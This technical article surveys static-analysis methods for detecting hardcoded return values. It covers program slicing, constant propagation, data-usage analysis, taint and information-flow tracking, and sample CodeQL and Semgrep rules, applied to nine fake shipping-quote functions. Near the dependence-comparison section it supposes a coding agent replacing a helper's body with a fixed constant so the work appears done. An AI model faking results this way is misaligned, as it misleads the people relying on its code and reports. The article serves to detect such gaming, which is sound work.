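| 4, `return 12.50` | nothing | nothing |

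The slice from line 4 contains only line 4. The log line depends on the fee, which depends on both parameters, but nothing depends on the log line. A tool can therefore report that neither parameter affects the quote, even though the function reads both.

A slice also exposes a fake that computes the fee and then overwrites it:

```python
fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
fee = 12.50
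return fee
```

Every path from the formula to the `return` passes through the second assignment, so the formula is outside the slice. A tool can also look for the statements that connect a particular parameter to the `return`, which are called a chop. Jackson and Rollins (1994) generalised slicing in this way in *Chopping*. If the chop between `weight_kg` and the `return` is empty, the weight has no effect on the return value.

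Exceptions complicate this slightly. If a caller passes text instead of a number for the weight, the formula in variant 3 fails and the `return` never runs. Strictly speaking, the `return` is then control-dependent on the formula, and a tool that models every possible exception would put both parameters in the slice. A tool for finding hardcoded results should ignore these dependences, because they affect whether the function returns a quote but not the amount.

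Variant 2 defeats the plain slice. With a single `return`, it looks like this:

```text
1  def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
2      if weight_kg > 20:
3          quote = 12.50
       else:
4          quote = 12.50
5      return quote
```

Line 5 is data-dependent on lines 3 and 4, and both are control-dependent on line 2, which reads the weight. The slice correctly excludes the distance but includes the weight. It records which statements can supply the quote but does not compare the values they supply.

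### Constant propagation

Constant propagation does compare the values. Wegman and Zadeck, in *Constant Propagation with Conditional Branches*, gave what became a standard algorithm for it. At each point in the program, every variable has one of three kinds of value:

- **not yet known**, meaning that the analysis has found nothing so far to stop it from being a constant;
- **one constant**, such as 12.50;
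- **varying**, meaning that the analysis cannot guarantee a single value.

These form a lattice, an ordered set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Here there are three levels, and a value can only move from "not yet known" towards "varying". Where two paths come together, the analysis combines their values with the join rule, which Wegman and Zadeck call the meet because they draw the lattice the other way up. For constants $c$ and $c'$ and any value $x$:

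$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{not yet known} \sqcup x &= x\\
c \sqcup c &= c\\
c \sqcup c' &= \text{varying} \quad (c \neq c')\\
\text{varying} \sqcup x &= \text{varying}
\end{aligned}
$$

If all of an expression's operands are constants, the analysis computes its value as the program would, so `25 / 2` becomes 12.50. If any operand varies, the result usually varies too.

In variant 2, the weight is varying because callers can pass any value, so either arm may run. Both arms assign 12.50, so line 5 joins two equal values and returns 12.50. Constant propagation therefore catches the single-`return` version, which SonarSource's rule on invariant returns does not cover. If the second arm assigned 13.00, the join would be varying.

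The algorithm also handles a branch that always goes the same way. Suppose a developer leaves a test switch on:

```python
use_stub = True
if use_stub:
    quote = 12.50
else:
    quote = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
return quote
```

A plain slice contains the formula and hence both parameters. An older form of constant propagation, which Gary Kildall published in 1973, treats both arms as able to run, so it joins 12.50 with a varying value and gets a varying result. Wegman and Zadeck's algorithm marks an arrow in the control-flow graph as executable only when it finds that the program could take it. Here `use_stub` is the constant True, so the arrow to the formula stays unmarked, and the join leaves out that arm and gives 12.50.

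Starting from "not yet known" matters in loops. This function computes a real charge on each pass and then restores the old quote:

```python
quote = 12.50
while distance_km > 0:
    saved = quote
    quote = 0.02 * distance_km
    distance_km = distance_km - 100
    quote = saved
return quote
```

At the top of the loop, the analysis joins the 12.50 from before the loop with the value from the end of the body. That second value starts as "not yet known", so the join is 12.50. Working through the body gives 12.50 again, which confirms the assumption. An analysis that started from "varying" would never recover the constant, because the value at the end of the body depends on the value at the top. The optimistic analysis always finishes because each value can change at most twice, from "not yet known" to a constant and then to "varying". But stopping it early can give wrong answers, because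 some of its assumptions may still be untested.

Wegman and Zadeck prove that their algorithm may miss constants but never reports a false one. It misses some because of how it treats expressions. In the one-line fake that evaded most lint rules, `25 / 2 + 0 * weight_kg * distance_km`, the product counts as varying under the general rule because the weight varies. Wegman and Zadeck add special rules for logical operators, so that, for example, `x or True` counts as true whatever `x` is. A similar rule for multiplication by zero would expose the fake. A compiler can't safely apply such a rule to floating-point numbers, because zero times infinity is not zero, but a tool that only warns a reviewer could.

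Variant 4, which puts 12.50 into a list and takes it out again, reverses the result for variant 2. Wegman and Zadeck's algorithm tracks only simple variables and treats any expression that it cannot evaluate in advance as varying. Without a model of how lists store and return values, it loses the constant at `quotes[0]`. Slicing still shows that the result doesn't depend on a parameter, because the slice contains the `return` and the line that creates the list, and neither reads one. "Varying" therefore means only that the analysis couldn't establish a constant, not that the result depends on the function's inputs.

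It makes sense to run both analyses and accept a report from either. Both over-approximate dependence, so neither wrongly reports that a parameter has no effect. However, both would still miss a function that branches on `weight_kg * distance_km > 2000` and creates the list `[12.50]` in each arm, because the slice contains both parameters and constant propagation cannot evaluate the list.

### Calls and single parameters

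A tool that assumes every call uses all its arguments finds no fault in variant 5, whose helper ignores both. A function summary removes the need for this assumption. The tool analyses the helper first and records which of its parameters may affect its result. If $S(g)$ is that set for a function $g$, then the result of a call depends on

$$\text{deps}\big(g(e_1, \dots, e_n)\big) = \bigcup_{i \in S(g)} \text{deps}(e_i).$$

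The set is empty for `look_up_rate`, so its return value does not depend on any parameter, and neither does the result of any caller that returns it. The summary can also record that `look_up_rate` always returns 12.50, which lets constant propagation continue through the call.

Summaries also catch a more deceptive version:

```python
def choose(estimate, fee):
    return estimate

fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
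return choose(12.50, fee)
```

This passes the correct fee to a function that discards it. The summary of `choose` contains only `estimate`, and the argument passed for `estimate` is a constant, so the quote depends on neither parameter.

Constants are harder to carry across calls. Wegman and Zadeck discuss analysing a separate copy of the helper for each call. This finds the most constants, but it can make the program much larger, and the copying would never end for a function that calls itself. If all calls share one copy, a parameter is constant only when every call passes the same value. A second call, `choose(9.00, fee)`, would make `estimate` varying, and the analysis would lose the constant 12.50 for the first call. The dependence summary would not change, because it records which parameters matter rather than their values.

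When a call can reach several implementations, a tool has to take the union of their summaries. If one carrier's `quote` method is a stub and another's is real, a call through the shared interface appears to depend on both parameters. The tool can find the stub only by reporting on each implementation separately.

Variant 8 needs a separate result for each parameter because it uses the weight but has a fixed distance charge. The quote varies with weight, so constant propagation reports nothing. The slice contains `weight_kg` but not `distance_km`, so the analysis can report that the quote doesn't depend on distance. It could still do so if the function logged the distance, but an unused-parameter rule would then report nothing.

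In the table below, the slice uses summaries for helpers, and constant propagation has no model of lists, dictionaries or external services.

| Variant | Parameters the slice rules out | Constant propagation gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1, bare constant | both | 12.50 |
| 2, identical arms | distance | 12.50 |
| 3, fee logged and dropped | both | 12.50 |
| 4, one-element list | both | varying |
| 5, idle helper | both | 12.50 |
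| 6, weight cancels | distance | varying |
| 7, table of tested inputs | neither | varying |
| 8, frozen distance | distance | varying |
| 9, service with fallback | neither | varying |

Variant 9 returns either a varying quote from the service or 12.50 from the exception handler, and joining the two values loses the constant. A tool could list the value at each `return` before the join. This would show the 12.50 fallback, along with many harmless constants, such as 0 for an empty order.

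Compilers use the same facts to make programs faster. If a function always returns 12.50 and has no other effects, a compiler can replace calls to it with the number. If a parameter of a private function affects nothing, the compiler can delete the parameter and any code that only computes its argument. An optimising compiler would reduce a C version of variant 2 to two instructions that load 12.5 and return it, so reading the compiled code is one way to spot such a fake. The compiler would keep the formula in variant 3 because the log uses it.

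### Urban and Müller's analysis of unused input

Compilers silently delete unused inputs, but Urban and Müller wanted to report them as errors. They were thinking of data science, where a program that skips part of its data still produces a plausible answer. Their best-known example is the 2010 economics paper "Growth in a Time of Debt", whose results omitted some countries partly because of a programming error. Urban's later course *Static Analysis for Data Science* (2024) adds the example of nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases missing from England's official figures in 2020, reportedly because of a spreadsheet's row limit.

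Their definition of an unused input covers programs that make random choices or never finish. Let $P$ be the set of all possible runs of a program. For a run $\sigma$, let $\sigma_0(i)$ be the starting value of input $i$ and $\sigma_\omega$ the outcome, which is either the final result or a special symbol for running forever. In slightly simplified notation, input $i$ is unused if

$$
\begin{aligned}
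\forall \sigma \in P,\ \forall v \neq \sigma_0(i),\ \exists \sigma' \in P:\quad & \sigma'_0(i) = v,\\
& \sigma'_0(j) = \sigma_0(j) \text{ for every other input } j,\\
& \sigma'_\omega = \sigma_\omega .
\end{aligned}
$$

Input $i$ is unused if, for every run, the program can still produce the same outcome when $i$ is changed to any other value. For a function that always finishes and makes no random choices, this is the same as the definition of independence given earlier.

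The difference shows when a function chooses at random. If it quotes either 12.50 or 11.00 at random for every parcel, two runs may return different quotes, but the weight is unused because both quotes are possible at any weight. The definition depends only on which quotes are possible, so the weight would still count as unused if heavy parcels were more likely to be quoted 12.50.

Urban and Müller's main example decides whether a student has passed three subjects. A bonus can make up for failing maths or science, but not English. With the same two mistakes, written as a function:

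```python
def has_passed(english, math, science, bonus):
    passed = True
    if not english:
        english = False   # mistake: should change passed
    if not math:
        passed = bonus
    if not math:          # mistake: should test science
        passed = bonus
    return passed
```

A student who fails English and science but passes maths gets True. An unused-parameter rule would flag `science`, which the function never reads, but would miss `english`, which the function reads only to make an assignment that has no effect.

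Urban and Müller compare three analyses on this program. They adapt the first from security, where noninterference means that secret inputs never affect public outputs. This analysis treats every input as secret and tracks which variables definitely don't depend on any of them. By the end, `passed` is no longer among these variables, so the analysis shows only that some input may affect it. Running the analysis once per input would give a separate result for each, but they consider this cumbersome for programs with a lot of data.

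The second analysis works backwards to find strongly live variables. A variable is strongly live if the program uses it to compute another strongly live variable, or reads it anywhere other than in an assignment. This rules out `science` but keeps `english`, which is read in the condition of an `if`. A condition is not an assignment, and the analysis doesn't check whether the `if` has any effect.

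The third is their own data-usage analysis, which makes that check. It also works backwards and marks each variable as used, not used, overwritten, or used only outside the current block. On the grades program it proceeds as follows:

1. At the `return`, it marks `passed` as used and everything else as not used.
2. In the last `if`, the assignment `passed = bonus` sets a variable that the program needs later. The analysis marks `passed` as overwritten and `bonus` as used.
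3. Because the block changes a needed variable, its condition matters, and the analysis marks `math` as used.
4. The middle `if` is identical and changes nothing.
5. The first `if` assigns only `english`, which nothing later needs, so the analysis ignores both the assignment and the condition.

At the top of the function, `english` and `science` are still marked as not used, which is correct.

| Analysis | Inputs reported as unused | Reliable if the program may run forever? |
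|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, all inputs together | none | no |
| Strongly live variables | science | yes |
| Data usage | English and science | no |

The last column reflects cases such as a function that loops forever if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg and otherwise returns 12.50. Under the definition, this function uses the weight, because it never returns a quote for heavier parcels. The strongly-live analysis treats the weight as live because the loop's condition reads it. The data-usage analysis treats it as unused unless the tool also marks variables in loop conditions as used. Treating the weight as unused is technically wrong, but it is probably more useful for finding hardcoded results, since every quote the function returns is 12.50.

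None of the three analyses would rule out a dependence on the weight in variant 2, because the branch sets a needed variable and they don't compare the two values. Urban and Müller acknowledge that the data-usage and strongly-live analyses, like slicing, rely on which variables appear in another variable's definition. They also extend their method to arrays by dividing each array into segments and marking each one separately. In a second grades program, a loop starts at position 1 instead of 0, and the analysis reports that the first grade is unused. The same technique could detect a function that accepts a list of parcels but prices only the first.

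### Lyra and the port to Infer

Urban and Müller implemented their analyses in Lyra, a prototype for a limited subset of Python that excludes user-defined classes. They demonstrated them on small examples and published no measurements on real programs. The first such measurements came from Ferreira's master's thesis, *Towards Automated Checking of Input Data Usage with Facebook Infer* (2021). Ferreira rebuilt the data-usage analysis inside Infer, Facebook's static analyser for several languages. Infer translates all of these languages into one intermediate language, but Ferreira's version supports only Java because it needs separate rules for recognising each language's inputs and outputs.

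Ferreira converted ten of Lyra's test programs to Java by hand, including the grades example. They averaged 25 lines. The port produced 16 reports, all correct by Ferreira's count. Lyra behaved similarly on the original programs and missed no faults. The perfect score should be treated with some caution because Ferreira also mentions expected false alarms on test programs with no output, where the analysis treats every variable as unused.

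The results on real code were very different:

| Code | Files checked | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra's test programs, converted to Java | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Neo4j Graph Data Science library | 40 | 0 | 371 |
| Ananas Desktop, a data analysis tool | 3 | 0 | 25 |

The 40 Neo4j files averaged 120 lines, so there was roughly one false alarm for every 13 lines. Ferreira attributes the false alarms to the fact that the analysis did not handle many imported packages and counted only returned or printed values as output. A constructor that stored its argument in an object therefore appeared to ignore it.

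Urban and Müller's proofs assume that the analysis knows every output and every way data can flow. The port broke that assumption, so these false alarms do not contradict the proofs. When a tool meets an unknown call, it should assume that the call uses all its arguments, which leads to misses rather than false alarms. A tool for hardcoded results could also skip constructors by checking only functions that return a value. Ferreira's trial is weak evidence of how many real faults such a tool would find, because nobody had planted any in the two projects and experienced programmers had written the code.

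### Comparing dependences before and after a change

Even a perfect analysis would report a flat-rate carrier, whose price rightly ignores the weight and distance. If an earlier version of the function exists, a tool can avoid this by comparing the two. It computes which parameters may affect the result before and after the change and reports any that have dropped out. Replacing the correct shipping function with variant 8 gives:

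```text
before:  weight_kg, distance_km
after:   weight_kg
lost:    distance_km
```

The flat-rate carrier causes no report because its list was empty before the change as well.

This approach dates from the 1990s. *Semantic Diff* (Jackson and Ladd, 1994) describes a tool that takes two versions of a procedure and summarises how their input-output behaviour differs. Renaming a local variable changes the text but produces no difference in the summary. Based on a preliminary experiment on changes to a large real-time system, Jackson and Ladd thought the approach was practical. A European Patent Office application, *Detection of modifications in computer programs* (1996), covers a related method that lists the dependences of both versions and treats the programs as equivalent if the lists match.

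That last step goes too far for finding hardcoded results. Raising the charge from 0.50 to 0.60 per kilogram changes nearly every quote but no dependence. The lookup table in variant 7 also has the same dependences as the correct function. A lost dependence is more informative but not conclusive, because the analysis can prove that the parameter has no effect after the change, but not that it had one before. For example, if a developer removes an `if` with identical arms from a flat-rate function, a comparison based on slices reports that the weight no longer matters, even though it never affected the result.

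The comparison also needs an earlier version that worked, so it can't check a function that a coding agent writes from scratch unless someone has listed the parameters that ought to matter. The comparison is most useful when the fault is far from the function where it shows up. Suppose `shipping_quote` calls a working `look_up_rate`, and an agent replaces the body of `look_up_rate` with `return 12.50`. A text comparison shows no change in `shipping_quote`, but its dependence summary loses both parameters. Any invoice or checkout function that relied on `shipping_quote` for those dependences loses them too.

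## When do taint tracking and information-flow analysis give the right answer?

Many development teams already run a security scanner that uses taint tracking, often to find text from a web form that ends up inside a database command. The scanner marks data from chosen places, called sources, follows the marks from statement to statement, and raises an alarm if one reaches a chosen destination, called a sink. The same scanner can look for ignored inputs if the sources are a function's parameters and the sink is its return value. However, a reviewer looking for hardcoded results needs the alarm reversed, so that the scanner reports every parameter that has no path to the return value.

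### How the reversal changes the errors

Suppose a correct quote leaves the arithmetic to a pricing library:

```python
import tariffs

def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
    return tariffs.price(weight_kg, distance_km)
```

Scanners often skip the source code of libraries and rely on models, which are short descriptions of how data passes through each library function. If nobody has modelled `tariffs.price`, the scanner falls back on a default assumption. If the default is that nothing passes through, both marks stop at the call. In security use this could hide a real leak, but here it causes a false alarm, because the tool reports that a correct function ignores both parameters. If the default is that the call passes on everything it receives, the tool clears this function, but it would also clear a library stub that always returned 12.50.

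| Mistake in the scanner's picture of the program | When looking for leaks | When looking for ignored inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a real flow is missing | miss | false alarm |
| it contains a flow that does not exist | false alarm | miss |

Scanners make different assumptions about unknown library functions. GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries* explains that CodeQL, an engine that runs queries over source code, assumes no data flow through a Go library function until somebody writes a model for it. Tweag (2025) warns that CodeQL does not inspect the source of a Python project's dependencies, so users need to model them. Nyx, a smaller scanner, also stops taint at unknown library calls. Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, instead assumes that an unknown library function passes taint from its arguments to its return value, according to Pyre. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques*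 explains that the Semgrep scanner makes the same assumption by default.

For finding hardcoded results, the default in Pysa and Semgrep is the better starting point, as Ferreira's false alarms from unhandled packages suggest.

It can still be useful to run the analysis twice, once assuming that unknown calls pass taint on and once assuming that they don't. In Semgrep, the option `taint_assume_safe_functions` switches between the two. If the weight doesn't reach the return value even when unknown calls pass taint on, it probably has no effect. If it fails to reach the return value only under the other assumption, a reviewer has to check the library code to see whether the weight has an effect.

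### Explicit and implicit flows

A function with no library calls at all can also mislead a taint tracker:

```python
def is_heavy(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg > 20:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

The result depends on the weight, since 20 kg gives False and 21 kg gives True. But no assignment or argument passes the weight to the result. Both return values are constants, and the weight only decides which `return` runs. Information passed through an assignment or argument is an explicit flow, and information passed through the choice of branch is an implicit flow. Ghindici, Simplot-Ryl and Talbot (2007) give a minimal example of each in *A sound dependency analysis for secure information flow (extended version)*. The assignment `l=h` is an explicit flow because it copies `h` into `l`. A branch on `h` that sets `l` to 1 or 0 is an implicit flow because anyone who reads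 `l` can learn something about `h`.

Taint trackers usually follow explicit flows only. Nyx's documentation gives nearly the same branch as an example of what the tool can't detect. Such a tracker would falsely report that `is_heavy` ignores its input. The false alarm disappears if the programmer writes `return weight_kg > 20`, because the weight is then part of the returned expression.

Tracking implicit flows corrects the result for the original version. The condition reads the weight, so the analysis treats the value returned by either arm as dependent on the weight. Variant 2 has the same structure but returns 12.50 in both arms, so the analysis wrongly treats its output as dependent on the weight too.

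An analysis that includes implicit flows also finds that variant 2 depends on the weight, so it misses the fake. An analysis that tracks only explicit flows gets variant 2 right but `is_heavy` wrong. The two functions differ only in whether the constants in their branches are equal, and neither analysis compares those constants.

Designers of security scanners have a practical reason to leave out implicit flows. Ordinary programs branch on user input very often, and a scanner that followed every such branch would mark so much data that it would raise more alarms than its users could review.

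### Noninterference

Mastroeni (2013), in *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security*, credits noninterference, the guarantee that secret inputs never affect public outputs, to Goguen and Meseguer. For a deterministic program $P$ with secret input $s$ and public input $v$, it says

$$\forall v,\ \forall s_1, s_2:\quad P(s_1, v)^{\circ} = P(s_2, v)^{\circ},$$

where the small circle means that only the public outputs count. If the weight is the secret, the distance is public and the quote is the only public output, this is the earlier formula for a quote that ignores weight.

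Hunt and Sands (2021), in *A Quantale of Information*, use a more flexible notation that can also describe partly hardcoded functions. Let $R$ be a relation that says which inputs count as the same, and $Q$ one that says which outputs do. Then

$$f : R \Rightarrow Q \quad\text{means}\quad a \mathrel{R} a' \implies f(a) \mathrel{Q} f(a').$$

Let $\mathit{Id}$ be the relation in which a value counts as the same only as itself, and $\mathit{All}$ the relation in which all values count as the same. Different choices of $R$ give different degrees of dependence:

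- $f : \mathit{All} \Rightarrow \mathit{Id}$ means that any two inputs give equal results, so $f$ is constant. Variants 1 to 6 satisfy it.
- If $R$ treats parcels of equal weight as the same, $f : R \Rightarrow \mathit{Id}$ means that the quote depends on the weight at most. Variant 8, with its frozen distance charge, satisfies this. The correct function does not, because it charges 12.50 for (5, 300) and 12.52 for (5, 301).
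- If $R$ treats two weights as the same whenever they fall on the same side of the 20 kg limit, `is_heavy` satisfies the statement. It uses its input, but only that much of it.

Hunt and Sands point out that information-flow properties are almost always upper bounds. By convention, `x * y` depends on both variables, even though `x` makes no difference when `y` is zero. The task of writing a shipping quote requires a lower bound instead, because the price must depend on at least the weight and distance. An upper bound can therefore show that a function fails the task, but not that it passes.

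### Typing rules for flows

Denning's influential 1976 lattice model of information flow gives every variable a security level. An order on the levels, written $\sqsubseteq$, determines where information may flow, and data computed from several variables gets the combination, or join, of their levels. In the simplest lattice, low information may flow to high variables but not the other way round.

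For finding ignored inputs, sets of parameters make better levels than "low" and "high":

```text
          {weight, distance}
           /              \
      {weight}         {distance}
           \              /
                 { }
```

Here $\sqsubseteq$ means "is a subset of", the join $\sqcup$ is set union, and a constant's level is the empty set. One pass over the function then covers every parameter, which avoids the repeated runs that Urban and Müller considered cumbersome. *Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow* (Assaf, Naumann and colleagues, 2016) derives an analysis of this kind, which over-approximates the set of inputs that influence each variable's final value.

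In 1996, Volpano, Smith and Irvine recast Denning's approach as a type system, which accepts a program only if every statement obeys certain rules. The two rules that matter here are those for assignments and conditionals. In a common later notation, $\Gamma(x)$ is the level of variable $x$, and $pc$ is the combined level of all conditions that decide whether the current statement runs:

$$
\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell \qquad \ell \sqcup pc \sqsubseteq \Gamma(x)}
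     {\Gamma, pc \vdash x := e}
\quad\text{(assignment)}
$$

$$
\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \ell \qquad \Gamma,\, pc \sqcup \ell \vdash c_1 \qquad \Gamma,\, pc \sqcup \ell \vdash c_2}
     {\Gamma, pc \vdash \texttt{if } e \texttt{ then } c_1 \texttt{ else } c_2}
\quad\text{(conditional)}
$$

In each rule, the statement below the line is acceptable if everything above the line holds. The assignment rule requires the level of $x$ to include whatever the expression $e$ depends on, which covers explicit flows, and whatever determines whether the assignment runs, which covers implicit flows. The conditional rule adds the level of the condition to $pc$ before checking the two branches.

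To type a function, we can treat `return e` as an assignment to a variable called `result` and look for the smallest level of `result` that satisfies the rules. Variant 8 needs only the assignment rule:

```text
result := 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 6.00
```

The expression has level {weight}. No condition controls the statement, so $pc$ is empty. The rule requires $\{\text{weight}\} \sqsubseteq \Gamma(\texttt{result})$, and the smallest solution is {weight}. The distance is not in that set, so the tool reports it.

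The function `is_heavy` needs both rules:

1. The condition `weight_kg > 20` has level {weight}.
2. The conditional rule adds this level to $pc$, so both arms start with $pc$ = {weight}.
3. In the first arm, `result := True` assigns a constant, whose own level is empty. Together with $pc$, the assignment requires $\{\text{weight}\} \sqsubseteq \Gamma(\texttt{result})$.
4. The assignment of False in the other arm gives the same requirement.

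The smallest level is again {weight}, which is correct. Replacing both True and False with 12.50 changes none of the steps, because the rules give every constant the empty level, so variant 2 also gets {weight}. Deleting $pc$ from both rules leaves an analysis that tracks only explicit flows and gives `is_heavy` the empty level.

Rules in this style give each variable a single level for the whole program, so they miss further fakes. An earlier fake computed the correct price in `fee`, then overwrote `fee` with 12.50 and returned that value. The first assignment forces the level of `fee` to contain both parameters, and `result` inherits them, so the type system misses this fake, although a backward slice exposes it. Flow-sensitive analyses let a variable's level change from one statement to the next. After `fee = 12.50`, the level of `fee` is empty, so the analysis reports both parameters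 as ignored.

### What the two kinds of flow find in the nine variants

The table below is for a flow-sensitive analysis that enters helper functions and assumes that external services pass on all their arguments.

| Variant | Reported as ignored, explicit flows only | Reported as ignored, explicit and implicit flows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, bare constant | both | both |
| 2, identical arms | both | distance |
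| 3, fee logged and dropped | both | both |
| 4, one-element list | both | both |
| 5, idle helper | both | both |
| 6, weight cancels | distance | distance |
| 7, table of tested inputs | neither, or both (see below) | neither |
| 8, frozen distance | distance | distance |
| 9, service with fallback | neither | neither |

The right-hand column is the same as for the backward slice, which also follows conditions.

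The result for Variant 7 depends on how the tool treats lookups, because the parameters select a price already stored in a table. By default, Semgrep treats a lookup with a tainted index as tainted, but an option reverses this. Variant 7 calls `get` instead of using square brackets, so the setting for unknown functions also applies. With both options on, the price counts as untainted, and the tool reports that neither parameter has an effect. That claim is wrong, but the report is still useful to a reviewer because the function is a fake.

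The same table written as a chain of conditions needs no special setting:

```python
if (weight_kg, distance_km) == (5, 300):
    return 12.50
if (weight_kg, distance_km) == (10, 100):
    return 11.00
return 10.00
```

An analysis that tracks only explicit flows flags both parameters here as ignored, while one that also tracks implicit flows does not. Tracking explicit flows alone therefore tests whether the function builds any part of its result from the parameter, which is narrower than testing for dependence. This is arguably the better test for a price that should come from a formula. It gives the wrong answer for functions like `is_heavy`, which should return one of a few fixed answers, and for a legitimate price list that charges 3.20 up to 2 kg and 5.80 up to 10 kg.

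If a reviewer runs both analyses and neither finds a path from a parameter to the output, the parameter almost certainly has no effect, provided that the tool's models are complete. If the only path is implicit, the parameter at most selects among fixed values, and the reviewer has to check whether the task called for a calculation. Running constant propagation first can exclude variant 2 from this second case, since it gives 12.50 for variant 2 and "varying" for `is_heavy`.

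### Flows in CodeQL and Semgrep

GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes two kinds of tracking in CodeQL. Normal data flow follows a value only while it stays the same, and taint tracking also follows values derived from it. In `y = x + 1`, only taint tracking follows `x` to `y`. A search for ignored inputs needs taint tracking because a price calculated from a weight is a derived value. Normal data flow would wrongly report that the correct shipping function ignores the weight.

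CodeQL represents a program as a graph whose nodes are the elements that carry values at run time. Expressions have nodes, but `if` statements do not, because they only determine which code runs. So by default, the graph does not connect the condition in `is_heavy` to the True or False in its branches.

Arithmetic also needs attention, because these libraries were designed mainly for text and file paths. According to GitHub's *Class TaintTracking::StringConcatenationTaintStep*, the JavaScript library lets taint through every `+` because addition can't easily be distinguished from joining strings. The Python library is stricter with division. In *Missing taint flow*, Cheap-Cheer (2025) asked why a query had failed to follow a value into a file path, and a reply explained that `/` carries taint from its right-hand side only when type tracking can identify the left-hand side. A reviewer should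 therefore add a rule for arithmetic before trusting a report on a numerical function.

Semgrep's treatment of branches is similar. In Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, the call `sink("foo" if tainted else "bar")` produces no finding, because neither string is tainted. Three of Semgrep's settings look as if they would add implicit flows or make `return` a sink, but none does quite what a reviewer needs:

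- `exact: false` makes every part of the sink expression count, including the condition. It would find the weight in `return True if weight_kg > 20 else False`, but not in the version with separate `if` and `return` statements. It would also find the weight in a one-line form of variant 2.
- `control: true`, available in the paid version, tests whether the program can get from one place to another. The start of a function can nearly always reach its `return`, so this would make almost every parameter look used.
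- `at-exit: true`, also in the paid version, matches the places where a function ends. It gives a finding at `return 0` if any tainted variable is still around at that point, even though 0 is not tainted. Since the parameters are themselves variables, every fake that returns a constant would look dependent.

Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* also lists as limitations that the engine analyzes paths that can't happen, doesn't track individual list elements and isn't guaranteed to be sound. The engine does include constant propagation, so a search for `return 42` also finds `return x` where `x` must be 42. A search for `return 12.50` would find a fake that stores the number in a variable before returning it.

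### A query from parameter to return value

The following CodeQL query reports parameters with no tracked path to a return value. It uses the building blocks in GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python*:

```ql
import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.TaintTracking

predicate returned(DataFlow::Node value, Function f) {
  exists(Return r | r.getScope() = f and value.asExpr() = r.getValue())
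}

module Config implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof DataFlow::ParameterNode }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) { returned(n, _) }
  // let taint pass through arithmetic
  predicate isAdditionalFlowStep(DataFlow::Node a, DataFlow::Node b) {
    exists(BinaryExpr e |
      a.asExpr() = [e.getLeft(), e.getRight()] and b.asExpr() = e)
  }
}

module Flow = TaintTracking::Global<Config>;

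from DataFlow::ParameterNode p, Function f
where
  p.getScope() = f and
  returned(_, f) and
  not exists(DataFlow::Node v | returned(v, f) and Flow::flow(p, v))
select p, "No tracked flow from this parameter to a return value"
```

The `not` near the end is the reversal. The condition `returned(_, f)` skips functions that return nothing, such as constructors. The query tracks global flow, which crosses function boundaries, so it can follow flow into the helper in variant 5 and find that no flow comes out. Global tracking takes much more time and memory than tracking within one function, so it makes sense to restrict the sources to functions that a change has touched. To add implicit flows, a reviewer could write another flow step from each `if` condition to the values that its arms assign or return. This step would play the role of $pc$ in the typing rules.

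A Semgrep rule for the weight would contain:

```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - patterns:
      - pattern-inside: |
          def shipping_quote($WEIGHT, ...):
            ...
      - focus-metavariable: $WEIGHT
pattern-sinks:
  - patterns:
      - pattern: return $VALUE
      - focus-metavariable: $VALUE
```

A Semgrep taint rule reports only paths that exist, so finding the functions without one requires a separate script that lists all the functions and removes those with a finding. The distance parameter also needs its own rule. If distance and weight were both sources in the same rule, Semgrep would report only one trace to each sink, and a path from the weight could hide the fact that there is none from the distance.

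Both the query and the rule can lose a real flow in several places, and each loss causes a false alarm.

**Fields.** Data can pass through an object under two names:

```python
def shipping_quote(order, weight_kg, distance_km):
    bill = order.bill
    bill.fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
    return order.bill.fee
```

`bill` and `order.bill` are the same object, but Semgrep attaches taint to variables rather than to objects in memory. The mark on `bill.fee` never reaches `order.bill.fee`, so the tool reports both the weight and the distance. Fields can also cause misses. If the function takes a single `parcel` object and uses only its weight, the query finds a path from `parcel` and reports nothing. To find the frozen distance, the reviewer would have to list the fields the task requires and check each one.

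A function might pass the parcel to `update_fee`, which stores a price in a global variable, and then return that variable. Nyx does not track globals from one function to another, so it would show no path from either parameter to the return value.

If the caller passes in the pricing function as a callback, the analyzed code doesn't show which function will run. Pyre's documentation gives this as a typical case in which Pysa assumes that taint passes through the call. Nyx finds no target for such calls. Some callbacks need an explicit rule. For example, when Java code calls `forEach` on a list of parcels, Semgrep needs a custom rule to carry taint from the list to each parcel.

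For library functions that CodeQL doesn't model, users can write a summary model describing which inputs flow to which outputs. A simpler method is to add a flow step to the query from every argument of an unknown call to its result. The step should exclude calls whose code is available, because otherwise the idle helper in variant 5 would appear to use its arguments.

### A dependency graph for Java bytecode

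Security tools normally require users to specify in advance which data is secret. The analysis by Ghindici and colleagues does not, which makes it a closer fit for finding ignored inputs. It works on Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs, and builds a graph of how a method's inputs may influence its outputs. A security team can attach security levels to the finished graph and change them later without repeating the analysis. A reviewer looking for hardcoded results can use the graph without any levels.

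The nodes of the graph are objects, constants and the initial values of inputs. An arrow from an object to a value means that the value may influence one of the object's fields, and a label on the arrow gives the field and whether the flow is direct or implicit. Suppose a Java version of variant 8 writes its price into an object:

```java
void fill(Quote q, double weightKg, double distanceKm) {
    q.price = 4.00 + 0.50 * weightKg + 6.00;
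}
```

The graph has direct arrows labelled `price` from `q` to `weightKg` and to the constants in the formula. It has no path from `q` to `distanceKm`.

For implicit flows, the analysis finds the region of each branch, which is the set of instructions that can run before its two sides meet again. It gives each assignment in the region an extra arrow to the value that the branch tests. In an example from Ghindici and colleagues, a method sets `v` to one of two objects, depending on an integer `h`. After the branch, it sets `v.f` to 0 in either case. Both objects still get an implicit arrow to `h`, because anyone who sees which object changed can learn something about `h`.

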